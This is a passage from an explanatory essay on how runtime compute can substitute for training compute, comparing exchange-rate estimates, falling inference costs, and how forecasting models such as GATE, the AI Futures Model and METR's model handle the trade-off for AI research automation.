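Developers have since moved far along this curve. Starting from 20 tokens per parameter, the 6-to-1 cut-off comes at roughly 12,000, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B is past it at about 21,000. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2023) found that quality kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, but a small model can keep improving without ever matching a large one. Ruiloba Portilla cites an estimate by de Vries that the smallest practical model is about 30% of the Chinchilla-optimal size. That would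 stop the exchange after only half an order of magnitude of runtime compute, before the steep part of the curve.

### Why the techniques do not simply add up

Combining five techniques that each save 1 OOM will not necessarily save 5 OOM. Villalobos and Atkinson confirmed that two such techniques can at least sometimes save the full 2 OOM, but they regarded this as a special case because techniques often work by the same mechanism.

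Overtraining and pruning are the clearest example of methods that combine poorly. Both produce a model with fewer parameters, but pruning works when many parameters contribute little, and a small model trained on a vast amount of text has few such parameters. Overtraining and tree search combine much better, because overtraining reduces the compute for each step and tree search changes how many steps the system explores. Longer reasoning and repeated sampling are probably in between. Both give the model more chances to avoid or correct a mistake, so neither can improve results on a problem the other has already solved.

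For this reason, Villalobos and Atkinson expected a third technique to add little, and estimated the combined range at 2 to 3 orders of magnitude. Even that range depends on the task, since tree search and chain of thought seemed to help mostly with problems that break down into steps. In his conversation with Sequoia Capital, Brown gives an example of a problem that doesn't: someone who doesn't know the capital of Bhutan can think about it for two years without getting any closer.

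Two orders of magnitude is still a large range, about the difference in training compute between successive GPT models such as GPT-3 and GPT-4. With enough runtime compute, a developer could therefore get some of the next generation's abilities early on suitable tasks. At AlphaCode's exchange rate, this would take about 1,000 times as much compute per task, too much to offer the result to millions of users. Villalobos and Atkinson inferred that more capable versions of deployed models probably already existed, or could be made, but were too expensive to release at scale.

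Davidson estimates that the exchange could save 1 to 3 OOMs of training compute for full automation, almost the same as the 2 or 3 OOMs that Villalobos and Atkinson reached by combining techniques. But their figure is for tasks that suit those techniques, and some tasks allow almost no saving. Full automation includes those tasks, so an average over favourable ones overstates how much the exchange can save. Their evidence does not limit forecasts about software or mathematics alone in this way, since developers can often check the results there.

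### The starting point decides what is left

Even if the range spans 2 OOMs of training compute, a developer can save less than that if it has already used part of the range. Suppose a technique allows runtime compute to vary by a factor of 30 along the efficient part of the curve. A model at the low end can use 30 times more runtime compute and need less training. A model at the high end already uses that much, so its developer can only trade in the other direction, by training more to reduce runtime compute.

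GPT-3 and Chinchilla used neither pruning nor overtraining, so those techniques could still reduce runtime compute. They also answered without search or chain of thought, which could increase it. Villalobos and Atkinson therefore placed the language models of 2023 near the middle of the combined range. They expected later models to move towards low runtime compute, because a company that serves a great many answers has a strong reason to reduce the cost of each one.

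Ruiloba Portilla estimates that model size relative to the Chinchilla optimum has been shrinking by a factor of 0.58 a year, which halves it about every 15 months. Overtraining these smaller models further would save little runtime compute, but developers can now make the reverse exchange. A developer who had planned to train a model a sixth of the optimal size could save more than 1 OOM of training compute by training the optimal-size model on much less data, though running it would take 0.8 OOMs more compute. This exchange has an r of about 0.7, so it adds less runtime compute for each OOM of training compute saved than any of the sampling methods.

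Reasoning systems moved in the other direction. In Brown's account, OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, worked for seconds at a time, and its successor, o3, worked for minutes. The model that reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad worked for hours, and the agent systems of 2026 worked for days or weeks. A benchmark score from such a system already reflects a great deal of runtime compute. Forecasters who attribute that score to the training run alone, and then subtract another 2 or 3 orders of magnitude of training compute for the exchange, count part of the saving twice.

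### How the 2023 estimate has aged

The empty row for chain of thought matters more than any number in the table. In 2023 a user could either ask a model to reason step by step or not, so Villalobos and Atkinson had only two points and could not determine a span. The o1 team later used reinforcement learning to train its model to produce long chains of reasoning, in which it would correct errors and try other approaches. Developers could then increase reasoning length gradually, and longer reasoning eventually used far more runtime compute than the techniques that Epoch AI had been able to measure.

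The older ways of spending runtime compute on language models ran out quickly. Majority voting, which takes the most common answer from many attempts, raised the score of Google's Minerva model on a set of competition mathematics problems from 33.6% to 50.3%. According to Brown, the gains from voting stop before 100 samples, so it spans less than 2 OOMs of runtime compute. Going from ten seconds of reasoning to a week increases the time by almost 5 OOMs. That isn't a measured exchange range, because each stage used a different and better-trained model, and it doesn't show how much training the extra time replaced. But it makes a fixed limit of about 1.5 OOMs of runtime compute per technique hard to defend outside the models of 2020 to 2023.

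The useful amount of runtime compute also seems to depend on training. In No Priors' *Why Traditional Benchmarks Fail Modern AI Models*, Brown says that GPT-3 could not have done much with a budget of $10 million, whereas current models can use that much. Brown's *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute* claims more generally that performance depends increasingly on runtime compute as language models become more capable. In Epoch AI's table, the range of the exchange grew with scale mainly where answers were easy to check, and this growth weakens the case for a short range.

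The short-range case can still largely hold on the question that matters most for takeoff, which is how far runtime compute can make up for a smaller training run. If only well-trained models can use a week of reasoning, the extra compute raises what the best models can do without letting weak ones catch up. The rough L-shapes that Ruiloba Portilla found in recent benchmark scores also suggest this.

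## The case that runtime compute is a costly substitute for training

Toby Ord accepts that runtime compute can replace training compute, but he objects to the cost. A developer pays for a training run once and spreads the cost across all later users, whereas runtime compute costs money on every task. Ord's Forethought essay compares the earlier AI business to software, which is expensive to develop but adds little cost for each new customer. If the next two orders of magnitude of compute go to runtime instead of training, every customer becomes expensive to serve.

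Take a developer who planned a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. It trains with 10²⁵ FLOP instead and makes up the difference by using ten times as much compute on each answer, so r is 1. The smaller run saves 9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Suppose the larger model would have had 100 billion active parameters and written 1,000 tokens per answer. Each of its answers would take 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and each answer from the replacement takes 2 × 10¹⁵, which is 1.8 × 10¹⁵ more. The saving is gone after

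9 × 10²⁵ ÷ (1.8 × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10¹⁰ answers,

or 50 billion. At the 100 billion words a day that Altman once reported for OpenAI, or about 133 billion tokens, that takes about 375 days. At the recent estimate of 40 quadrillion tokens a quarter for the whole industry, a company with a twentieth of the market gets there in a little over two days. If r is 1.5, the answers cost 32 times as much and the saving lasts for only 15 billion of them.

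For rare, valuable problems, however, extra runtime compute uses less total compute than extra training. A laboratory that wants 10,000 difficult proofs could use a million times the ordinary compute on each and still use only 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a small fraction of what it saved on training. The split between training and runtime that uses the least compute overall therefore depends on how many answers the developer expects to produce.

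Like Davidson, Ord thinks the first AI systems to match human workers could be very expensive to run. He adds that this would give governments and safety researchers some time to examine the systems before they changed the economy. The systems might also be slow. Ord cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that AI systems work 10 to 100 times faster than people, and a hundredfold increase in computation per task could eliminate that advantage.

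### How to read a logarithmic compute axis

OpenAI announced its reasoning model o1 in 2024 with a two-panel chart. One panel plots the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, against training compute for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against runtime compute. The points in each panel lie near a rising straight line, with compute on a logarithmic axis. Ord explains in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) that each equal gain on such a line requires multiplying compute by the same factor, even though the line looks like steady progress.

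In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord reads the runtime panel as a rise from about 20% to 80% for 100 times the compute, and finds a similar slope for other models and benchmarks. That is 30 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute, so every 10 points multiplies the compute by about 2.2. If a score of 20% takes 1 unit of compute, 70% takes about 46 and 80% takes 100, so the last 10 points use more compute than it took to reach 70%.

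Researchers got the same kind of line by brute force, running language models up to thousands of times on each problem and keeping the best solution. Between 20% and 80%, the results looked roughly straight on a logarithmic axis. Ord guesses that o1 does better than brute force, but the shape of its line isn't evidence of that. Shifting the line to the left only reduces the compute needed by a constant factor. He would be more impressed by a steeper line or a higher plateau, and he points to a chart of machine-learning research tasks that shows human experts improving much faster with extra time than language models do.

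His reading of the chart seems right, but the pattern is not unique to runtime compute. In Jones's Hex experiments, playing strength also rose with the logarithm of training compute. Percentage points on a benchmark are also not a natural unit of value, since the last 10 may cover the problems people most want solved. Runtime compute has the particular disadvantage that its exponentially growing cost recurs with each task.

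### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Developers could avoid the cost of extra runtime compute if they could get the same gains from training. The obvious method to try is reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Ord argues that RL is an inefficient way to improve language models, and that much of its benefit comes from teaching them to think for longer.

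In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling*, Ord compared Anthropic's reasoning model Claude Sonnet 3.7 with an earlier Sonnet that he assumes was its base. He separately estimated how much better the reasoning model was at the same number of tokens and how much it gained from using more, up to 30 times as many.

| Benchmark | Gain at equal length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
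|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (competition problems) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

The gain from longer reasoning in the last column should be credited to RL as well as to the extra tokens, because RL made those tokens useful. The table still shows that users had to pay for most of the improvement each time they wanted it.

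Ord estimates RL's efficiency from the slopes in OpenAI's chart. In the RL panel, 100 times more compute raises the score from about 33% to 66%, roughly half the slope of the runtime panel. He concludes that going from 20% to 80% takes 10,000 times more RL compute but only 100 times more runtime compute. Extrapolating from the rounded scores gives about 4,000 times more RL compute, but a longer curve covering o1 and its successor o3 comes closer to his figure, with 10,000 times more RL compute raising the score from 26% to 88%. Comparing the finished models gives a similar result, since o3 had about ten times as much RL as o1 and matched its scores with about a third of the tokens.

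So if a developer cuts only the RL part of training, r is about 0.5, far lower than the estimates for pre-training. Ord then combines three rough ratios to ask how much RL would match a whole GPT generation:

- Each generation from GPT-1 to GPT-4 used about 100 times more pre-training compute than the last, or 2 OOMs.
- Jones's and Villalobos and Atkinson's results suggest that 3 OOMs of runtime compute would do as much, which puts r at 1.5.
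- RL takes twice as many OOMs as runtime compute, which makes 6 OOMs, or a factor of 1,000,000.

The answer depends heavily on the middle step. If r is 1.2, as Jones's 9×9 Hex results imply, the factor is about 60,000, which is still an enormous increase.

Scaling up RL was still worthwhile at first, because developers had used so little of it. If RL adds 1% to the compute for pre-training, ten times more RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the pre-training compute, and the resulting model needs a third as many tokens. But xAI's chart for Grok 4 suggested that RL had already caught up with pre-training in 2025. From there, ten times more RL raises the total from 2 to 11 times the pre-training compute, a 5.5-fold increase, and each further tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total by almost ten. Ord calculates that a millionfold increase from Grok 4's level would take five years of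 the world's electricity production.

He therefore expected most further gains from reasoning models to come from more runtime compute. His broader conclusion, that developers may be losing the ability to turn compute into intelligence, also assumes that pre-training has stalled, which now looks doubtful. In November 2026 Epoch AI still estimated that frontier training compute had grown fivefold a year since 2020, although that total does not show how much of the increase went into pre-training.

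### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this argument. If a model can solve a task by thinking longer, extra runtime compute often seems more efficient than extra RL. RL also makes new tasks possible, but largely by letting models make use of longer outputs, so users still pay a lot to run them.

The reply is more sceptical about the factor of 10,000, which rests on slopes read off a few data points in a chart that OpenAI first published without numbers on the compute axis. Ord has since found a version with relative numbers, which confirms that both panels span a factor of 100, but there are still few data points. Better algorithms can also change the slope. In one comparison of RL methods, at much smaller scales than o1 or o3, the better method had more than twice the slope of a common alternative. OpenAI had little reason to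 economise on RL when it was a tiny part of the company's training costs.

Doubling the slope would change Ord's conclusion considerably. RL would then be as efficient per OOM as runtime compute, and matching a GPT generation would take 3 OOMs of RL instead of 6. That thousandfold increase would still be very expensive, but developers have managed similar increases before over several years.

Epoch AI's main objection is that high prices for a given capability do not last. Developers can train a smaller model on a larger one's reasoning, teach models to reason more concisely, and serve them with better software on cheaper chips. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score roughly 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Each token cost more, so the total cost fell by only a factor of 3 in eight months,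 equivalent to a factor of about 5 per year. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that the cost of a given capability generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 per year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years.

### How fast the price of a fixed capability falls

Ord had allowed for falling prices, but at a slower rate. In late 2024 the most expensive version of o3 scored 88% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, at about $3,000 per puzzle. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* puts the price of a human solution at roughly $5. Ord assumed that each year better algorithms cut the necessary compute threefold and computation became 1.4 times cheaper, so costs fell about fourfold a year. At that rate, a thousandfold fall would take five years.

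On this benchmark the price fell much faster. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, a score of 88% had cost roughly $4,500 per task a year before GPT-5.2. ARC Prize then recorded 90.5% for GPT-5.2 Pro at about $12 per task, nearly 400 times less. At Ord's rate, this drop would have taken more than four years. The starting price is uncertain, though. Ord (2025) noted that ARC Prize had raised its estimate for the cheaper version of o3 from $20 to $200 per task. A single famous benchmark that every developer wants to do well on is also a poor guide to prices in general.

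Broader measurements show costs falling more slowly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the price per token at a fixed score was falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, but price per token doesn't account for the growing number of tokens that reasoning models use. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) instead multiplied token prices by the number of tokens needed to run a whole benchmark, then estimated how fast that cost fell at equal performance, using the models that offered the best scores for their price.

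| Estimate | Period | Measure | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, six benchmarks | April 2023 to March 2025 | Price per token | 9 to 900 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, GPQA Diamond | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of the whole benchmark | 5.3 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, AIME | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of the whole benchmark | 11.7 times |
| Gundlach and colleagues, SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | April 2024 to November 2025 | Cost of the whole benchmark | 4.7 times |
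| Epoch AI, FrontierMath | April to December 2025 | Cost of the output tokens | about 5 times |

The SWE-bench figure comes from 13 data points, and its 90% interval ranges from a slight price rise to a 32-fold fall. List prices have kept falling since. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) reports that the median price of a million tokens fell from about $30 in early 2023 to under $0.50 in early 2026. That is about a fourfold fall each year, but it doesn't hold quality fixed.

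Some of the decline reflects competition, which can reduce a seller's margin only once. Gundlach and colleagues looked separately at models that anyone can download and run, where margins should be thin, and removed the effect of cheaper hardware. About a threefold decline a year remained, which they attribute to better algorithms. The newest pooled estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, is lower. It puts the gain in algorithmic efficiency on fixed tasks at about 2.5 times a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. Three of the four estimates he pools concern training, so they are indirect evidence about the efficiency of producing answers. With hardware improving 1.4-fold a year, his central figure gives a total gain of 3.5-fold a year, close to what Ord assumed.

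The decline may also slow. Epoch AI suspects that models below a certain size can't be good general agents no matter how developers train them, and that small models trained on larger models' outputs do better on benchmarks than in ordinary use.

### The newest answers are the expensive ones

Falling prices help users who can wait. While the cost of a fixed score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the record-holding model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year. Both would happen if computation became ten times cheaper but a new record took a hundred times more of it. The new record would then cost ten times as much as the old one did. On GPQA Diamond, holding the cost fixed roughly halves the measured rate of progress. The effect was much smaller on AIME and SWE-bench Verified, so progress at the frontier depends more on higher spending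 on some benchmarks than on others.

For someone using runtime compute to get a capability early, how fast prices fall matters less than how that rate compares with the growth of training compute. In the first section's example, a model with a hundredth of the training compute needed 1,000 times the runtime compute and came nearly three years before the full training run. A thousandfold fall in price takes three years at Epoch AI's faster rate and more than four at its slower one, so the large model is probably available by the time the small model's answers are cheap. The exchange therefore brings the capability forward mainly for buyers who will pay the high price in the meantime.

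The number of such buyers depends on what people would charge for the same work. In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used data from METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate. Task length is the time a human would need, and Ord divided the agent's budget by it to get an hourly cost. At their most economical task lengths, agents cost from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. Near the limit of their abilities, GPT-5 costs about $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, and o3 costs $350 an hour on tasks of an hour and a half.

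These upper figures are probably too high. METR estimated the prices of OpenAI's newer models from those of o1, an expensive model, and Ord suspects that the true costs were several times lower. His method is also flawed because he divides the budget by the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, although the budget is a cap that must also cover the longer tasks the agent sometimes completes.

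Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* argues that rising costs are not in themselves a bad sign, because longer tasks also cost more when people do them. An agent that uses eight times the compute on a task eight times as long is as competitive with people as before. The post says most progress in 2025 was probably of this kind, although its charts use invented data. Ord replies that the early part of METR's curves is even more favourable, with task length growing faster than compute. He is concerned about the later part, where the curves flatten and each slightly longer task takes a much larger budget.

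## The case for modelling training and runtime compute as separate inputs

To include the trade-off in a forecast, a modeller has to know how much runtime compute can replace a given amount of training compute on each kind of task, and Ord's figures show how uncertain that is even for software. Many modellers avoid this problem by using training compute to determine which tasks AI can do and runtime compute to determine how much of each task gets done. Published models vary in how strictly they keep to this division. Epoch AI's GATE, for example, has the same basic structure but by default lets one kind of compute substitute for the other.

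### A minimal threshold model

Let E be the effective compute of the largest training run so far. Each task i has a training threshold θᵢ and a runtime cost cᵢ, which is the compute that one unit of work takes. If a developer assigns runtime compute Iᵢ to the task, then

output on task i = Iᵢ ÷ cᵢ if E ≥ θᵢ, and 0 if E < θᵢ.

Suppose E is 10²⁷ FLOP and a task's threshold is 10²⁸ FLOP. The output is zero whether the developer assigns 10²⁰ or 10³⁰ FLOP of runtime compute to the task. Only a larger training run or better training algorithms can make the task possible. Once E passes 10²⁸ FLOP, doubling the runtime compute doubles the output.

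If a project needs all its tasks in fixed proportions, extra runtime compute on the tasks AI can already do doesn't help much. When AI does half of the tasks at negligible cost, people can move to the other half, and the project goes at most twice as fast. If AI does a share f of the tasks, the maximum speed-up is 1 ÷ (1 − f), a limit called Amdahl's law.

A model of AI research in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) is very close to this. The share of research tasks that AI can automate is

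f = 1 ÷ (1 + (H ÷ E)ᵛ),

where H is the effective compute at which AI can do half of the tasks, and v measures how quickly automation responds to further progress. The derivation includes AI labour, but it drops out of the result because people, who work more slowly, are always the bottleneck. Compute for running more AI workers therefore makes no difference, even on tasks that AI can do. Thomas Kwa, who wrote the note, wanted something easier to understand and more robust than the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a forecasting group's detailed simulation of AI research. His model has 8 parameters instead of 33. He also chose deliberately conservative assumptions, and the median forecast is still 99% automation in 2032.

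### From the brain's speed to the training run

The earliest compute-based forecasts used something closer to runtime compute. Hans Moravec, Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg predicted human-level AI from the number of operations per second that a brain performs. Cotra's 2020 Bio Anchors report instead estimated how much compute it would take to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, then forecast when better algorithms, cheaper chips and higher spending would make such a training run feasible.

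Cotra's estimate is a probability distribution, with some probability that no amount of compute would be enough. The core calculation gives a date for the training run but not the number of AI workers, and it has no term that lets runtime compute lower the training requirement. According to the AI Futures Project, Davidson's Full Takeoff Model (FTM) and GATE both adopted the training requirement from Bio Anchors and added gradual automation. Modelling gradual automation also required specifying how many AI workers there would be.

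### GATE has an exchange by default

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a simulated economy in which a planner divides investment and compute so as to maximise the value of people's consumption over time. Training and running AI draw on the same stock of effective compute. The largest training run would determine the share of tasks AI can do, as in the minimal model, except that GATE replaces E with

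extended capability = E × ι^(1/m).

Here ι is the factor by which runtime compute for a task can be increased above the minimum, and m is the same exchange rate as r. By default, m is 2 and ι is at most 100,000, so runtime compute can replace up to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute.

This has a large effect on automation. In GATE, the automated share of tasks rises linearly with the logarithm of extended capability, from 10% to 100%, which it reaches at about 3 × 10³⁶ effective FLOP. At the default settings the rise takes about 6 OOMs, so each OOM adds 15 percentage points. A training run of 10³⁴ effective FLOP is enough to automate 62% of tasks by itself, and all of them with the maximum runtime compute.

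The number of AI workers on a task is the task's runtime compute divided by the amount each worker needs. With a large enough training run, that amount ranges from 10¹⁵ effective FLOP a year for the easiest task to 10²⁴ for the hardest. If the training run is too small for a task by some factor, the runtime requirement increases by the square of that factor. In the example, the run is about 316 times too small for the hardest task, so each worker needs 10²⁹ FLOP a year. If the planner allocated another 10³⁴ FLOP a year to that task, it would add 100,000 workers, compared with 10 billion if the model were fully trained.

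As in the minimal model, the planner can't assign any runtime compute to a task when the training run is more than 2.5 orders of magnitude too small for it. Epoch AI keeps ι at its maximum throughout, because each task can use a different amount of runtime compute and being able to use more has no downside on tasks that don't need it.

*GATE* bases the size of the exchange on work by Villalobos and Atkinson, which it summarises as showing that runtime compute can increase by 2 to 6 orders of magnitude (OOMs), depending on the task. Epoch AI took 4 OOMs and added 1 for undoing overtraining, since GATE's minimum runtime compute assumes a heavily overtrained model. The resulting limit of 5 OOMs is generous as an average, because the figure of 6 was an extrapolation for tasks with easily checked answers and GATE applies the same limit to every task.

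The trade-off between training and runtime compute is the same for all tasks in the model, so it can't change the order in which AI automates them. *GATE* acknowledges that economic incentives in the model affect when AI automates a task but not which task comes next. Epoch AI chose the straight-line relationship between compute and automation to keep the model tractable. It also considers the link between efficiency gains and new capabilities too poorly understood to model the two separately.

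The model lets users set the tradeoff between training and runtime compute anywhere from 0.75 to 7 orders of magnitude of training compute, but they can't turn it off. Epoch AI's guide recommends using the model to study the general dynamics of automation and warns that its numbers are much less reliable. The default tradeoff accounts for up to 38 percentage points of automation, and the uncertainty about it is alone a good reason to take that warning seriously.

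### The AI Futures Model lets training save runtime compute, but not the reverse

The AI Futures Model divides the automation of AI research into stages. Coding comes first, followed by research taste, which is skill at choosing and interpreting experiments. Effective compute determines progress in both. The share of coding tasks that AI can do follows an S-shaped curve whose upper limit is set slightly above 100%, so that AI eventually automates all of them.

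The labour on each coding task is

human labour + η × runtime compute,

where η is the amount of work that AI does per unit of compute. Below the task's threshold, η is zero. Above it, η increases as a power of E ÷ θ. So runtime compute can't make a new coding task possible, but training beyond the threshold reduces the compute that each AI worker needs. GATE has the opposite arrangement. In GATE, runtime compute can make up for too little training, while training beyond a task's threshold doesn't reduce the effective compute that each worker needs.

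A fixed share of the company's compute runs AI coders, and the rest goes to training and experiments. The developers considered having the model optimise this split, but expected this to complicate the solution and to matter less than other improvements. Adding AI coders has diminishing returns. With the default exponent of about 0.5, a hundred times as much parallel coding labour counts as only ten times as much. Research taste depends only on effective compute, so the model leaves out any improvement in the choice of experiments from an AI considering each one for longer.

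The group bases its thresholds on trends in AI performance rather than comparisons with brains. The December 2025 version extrapolates METR's measurements of task length to the Automated Coder, an AI that could replace a project's entire coding staff. A 2026 update from the AI Futures Project adds two alternative extrapolations, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. A simplified version of the uplift method uses three numbers. The median estimates of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, are that uplift is now 2, the excess over 1 doubles every 5 months, and an Automated Coder corresponds to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months.

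Measurements like these already include some of the effect of trading runtime compute for training compute. Programmers get their speed-up from models that reason at length and try several fixes, so a forecaster who extrapolates the speed-up also extrapolates the growth of runtime compute. Adding a separate saving in training compute for that growth would count it twice. But the forecast then depends on the growth continuing. If runtime compute per task had been growing tenfold a year and r were 2, it would add half an OOM a year to the apparent growth of effective compute. If the apparent growth was 1 OOM a year, progress would halve once companies stopped increasing runtime compute per task.

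One of the model's developers said in a discussion of it that a large majority of the relevant recent gains had not come from runtime compute, and that otherwise the model should assume a slower trend. Ord attributed a larger share to runtime compute, estimating that longer reasoning accounted for 63% to 92% of one reasoning model's improvement on three benchmarks. But Ord was comparing two versions of Claude Sonnet, while the developer had in mind larger jumps, such as from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

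By the model's estimate, that jump was worth about 4 OOMs of effective compute. Ord's r of 1.5 for pre-training implies that 6 OOMs of runtime compute could replace it. The developer objected that on METR's tasks, GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, levels off at a task length of about ten minutes, whereas GPT-5 exceeds two hours. So no practical amount of runtime compute would let GPT-4o match GPT-5 on the longer tasks. This is good evidence for thresholds, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the training run's size, because OpenAI had also trained GPT-5 to use long reasoning.

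The definition of the Automated Coder also excludes very expensive automation. An Automated Coder has to match the productivity of the human coders it replaces, so a system that can do all their work at an unaffordable price doesn't qualify. The same developer explained that if such a system appeared in 2031 and became economical in 2035, the model's date would be 2035. The first demonstration of a capability is therefore likely to come before the model's date.

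In the 2026 update, the AI Futures Project also calls the idea that training compute is a single number determining capability "increasingly fraught", and the model's website now displays a combined benchmark score by default. The model still converts between that score and effective compute at a constant number of points per order of magnitude. The update also simulates the leading company's training run explicitly, since software improvements help only after the company has trained a model with them. This makes takeoff somewhat slower. Better runtime methods can often improve an existing model, so including an explicit exchange between training and runtime compute would remove part of the delay.

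### Forethought's model starts after the last threshold

A software intelligence explosion is a period in which AI improves AI software faster and faster without needing more chips. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson and Houlden simulate progress from the point when AI can fully automate AI research. They define that point by both ability and numbers. An AI company must be able to replace each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that each think 30 times as fast, which gives 900 times as much thinking per researcher.

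At this stage, AI has already passed the training threshold for every research task. Davidson and Houlden define software to include algorithms, data, fine-tuning and runtime techniques, such as the long reasoning of OpenAI's o1. A better way of using runtime compute therefore counts as software progress.

The calculation also converts every improvement into an equivalent number of parallel workers, according to the AI Futures Project. A smarter AI researcher counts as several ordinary ones, just as Davidson treated 100 billion weaker workers as equivalent to 1 billion AGIs. The AI Futures Project finds this unnatural and prefers to model the quality of research taste directly. That seems better for work that depends on insight, although a number of workers is easier to relate to a supply of chips.

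The exchange could still affect when the simulation should start. Suppose a company has enough chips to run 30 fast AI systems per human researcher, which together do as much thinking as 900 researchers. If the company reaches the necessary ability early by using 1,000 times as much compute for each system, the same chips provide only as much thinking as 0.9 researchers per human researcher. AI could perform every research task, but full automation in Davidson and Houlden's sense would come later.

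### Adding an exchange of 2 OOMs

The minimal model needs only a small change to include the tradeoff between training and runtime compute. A task becomes possible once E × 10ˣ reaches the task's threshold, where x is at most 2. Each unit of work then takes 10^(rx) times the ordinary runtime compute.

Suppose that r is 1.5 and that the largest training run in year 0 is 10²⁷ FLOP. There is enough runtime compute in year 0 for 10 million AI workers at the ordinary cost, and automating a task takes 1 million. Training runs and runtime compute both grow tenfold a year. If each task could use all the runtime compute, the results would be:

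| Training threshold (FLOP) | Year of automation without the exchange | Year with the exchange | Years saved | What limits the saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁸ | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | Runtime compute |
| 10²⁹ | 2 | 0.8 | 1.2 | Runtime compute |
| 10³⁰ | 3 | 1.4 | 1.6 | Runtime compute |
| 10³¹ | 4 | 2 | 2 | Both |
| 10³² | 5 | 3 | 2 | The 2-OOM cap |

Substituting runtime compute for training compute lets AI perform every task sooner, but the gain is smaller for early tasks because less runtime compute is spare when AI becomes able to do them. Takeoff therefore starts earlier and is also shorter, with the time between the first task and the last falling from 4 years to 2.8. In practice, the savings would be smaller because tasks would compete for the same chips.

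The tasks stay in the same order here because they all have the same exchange rate and cap. If only the 10³⁰ task had easily checked answers, and only that task allowed runtime compute to replace some training compute, AI would automate it in year 1.4, before the 10²⁹ task in year 2. A single ranking of tasks by training compute would then give the wrong order, and neither GATE nor the minimal model can represent the correct one.

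The effect is much larger in METR's model, where AI labour is never scarce. If AI can already do half of the research tasks, lowering every threshold by 2 OOMs raises the share to between 75% and 96%, depending on where v falls in METR's range. The maximum speed-up from automation rises from 2-fold to between 4-fold and 22-fold.

### When leaving the exchange out is harmless

That calculation treats the 2 OOMs as an addition to what AI companies already do. If their systems already used the full exchange, including it would not change the forecast. METR sets the starting share of automation from estimates of how much AI speeds up research today, and f depends only on the ratio of H to E. If the capability of every system is multiplied by 100, H must also be 100 times higher to fit the same estimate, which leaves the ratio unchanged. A similar cancellation occurs in the AI Futures Model, provided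 that runtime compute keeps growing as it has.

An equal shift in every threshold also doesn't affect a forecast of how long takeoff lasts, as long as runtime compute is plentiful. In the table above, the 10³¹ and 10³² tasks both arrive two years earlier, so the gap between them stays the same. The shift does matter for forecasting dates. A modeller who bases thresholds on brains, as Cotra did, has no recent measurements that could already reflect the exchange, so leaving it out makes the forecast too late. If there are no spare chips, however, nobody can use the exchange on a large scale, and the strict division is accurate enough.

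Separating the two inputs is therefore easiest to defend in models that base their thresholds on the measured performance of current systems. The table compares the models, with the FTM for reference.

| Model | What sets capability | What sets the number of AI workers | Can runtime compute lower a training threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio Anchors | Effective compute of the largest training run | The core calculation has no such number | No |
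| FTM | Effective compute of the largest training run, extended by runtime compute | Runtime compute divided by the requirement per worker | Yes, by default and up to a cap; users can switch it off |
| GATE | Effective compute of the largest training run, extended by runtime compute | Runtime compute on each task divided by that task's requirement per worker | Yes, by default, by up to 2.5 OOMs; users can change the amount |
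| AI Futures Model | Effective compute, with thresholds from trends in performance | A fixed share of compute, multiplied by an efficiency that grows with training | No, but the trends include past growth in runtime compute |
| METR's simpler model | Compute multiplied by software efficiency | AI labour is never the bottleneck | No |
| Davidson and Houlden | Progress in software, including runtime techniques | At the start, 30 systems per researcher at 30 times human speed | The simulation starts after AI has passed every threshold for research |

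## What measurements on language models show

GATE sets r at 2 for every task, while METR's simpler model leaves out the tradeoff. Measurements on language models fit neither choice well. On problems that a small model already solves some of the time, r is usually around 1, and on easy problems it can be close to zero. On problems a little beyond the small model's ability, no amount of runtime compute that researchers have tried makes up the difference.

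The exchange rate r describes small changes around the way developers normally run a model. A model's ceiling is the score at which more runtime compute stops helping it. The slopes of the score curves connect the two:

r = (points gained per OOM of training) ÷ (points gained per OOM of runtime compute).

If ten times more training compute adds 12 points and ten times more runtime compute adds 10, the ratio of the two gains, r, is 1.2. Near the ceiling, ten times more runtime compute might add only 1 point, which raises r to 12 and means runtime compute is no longer a practical substitute for training compute.

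### A comparison at equal total compute

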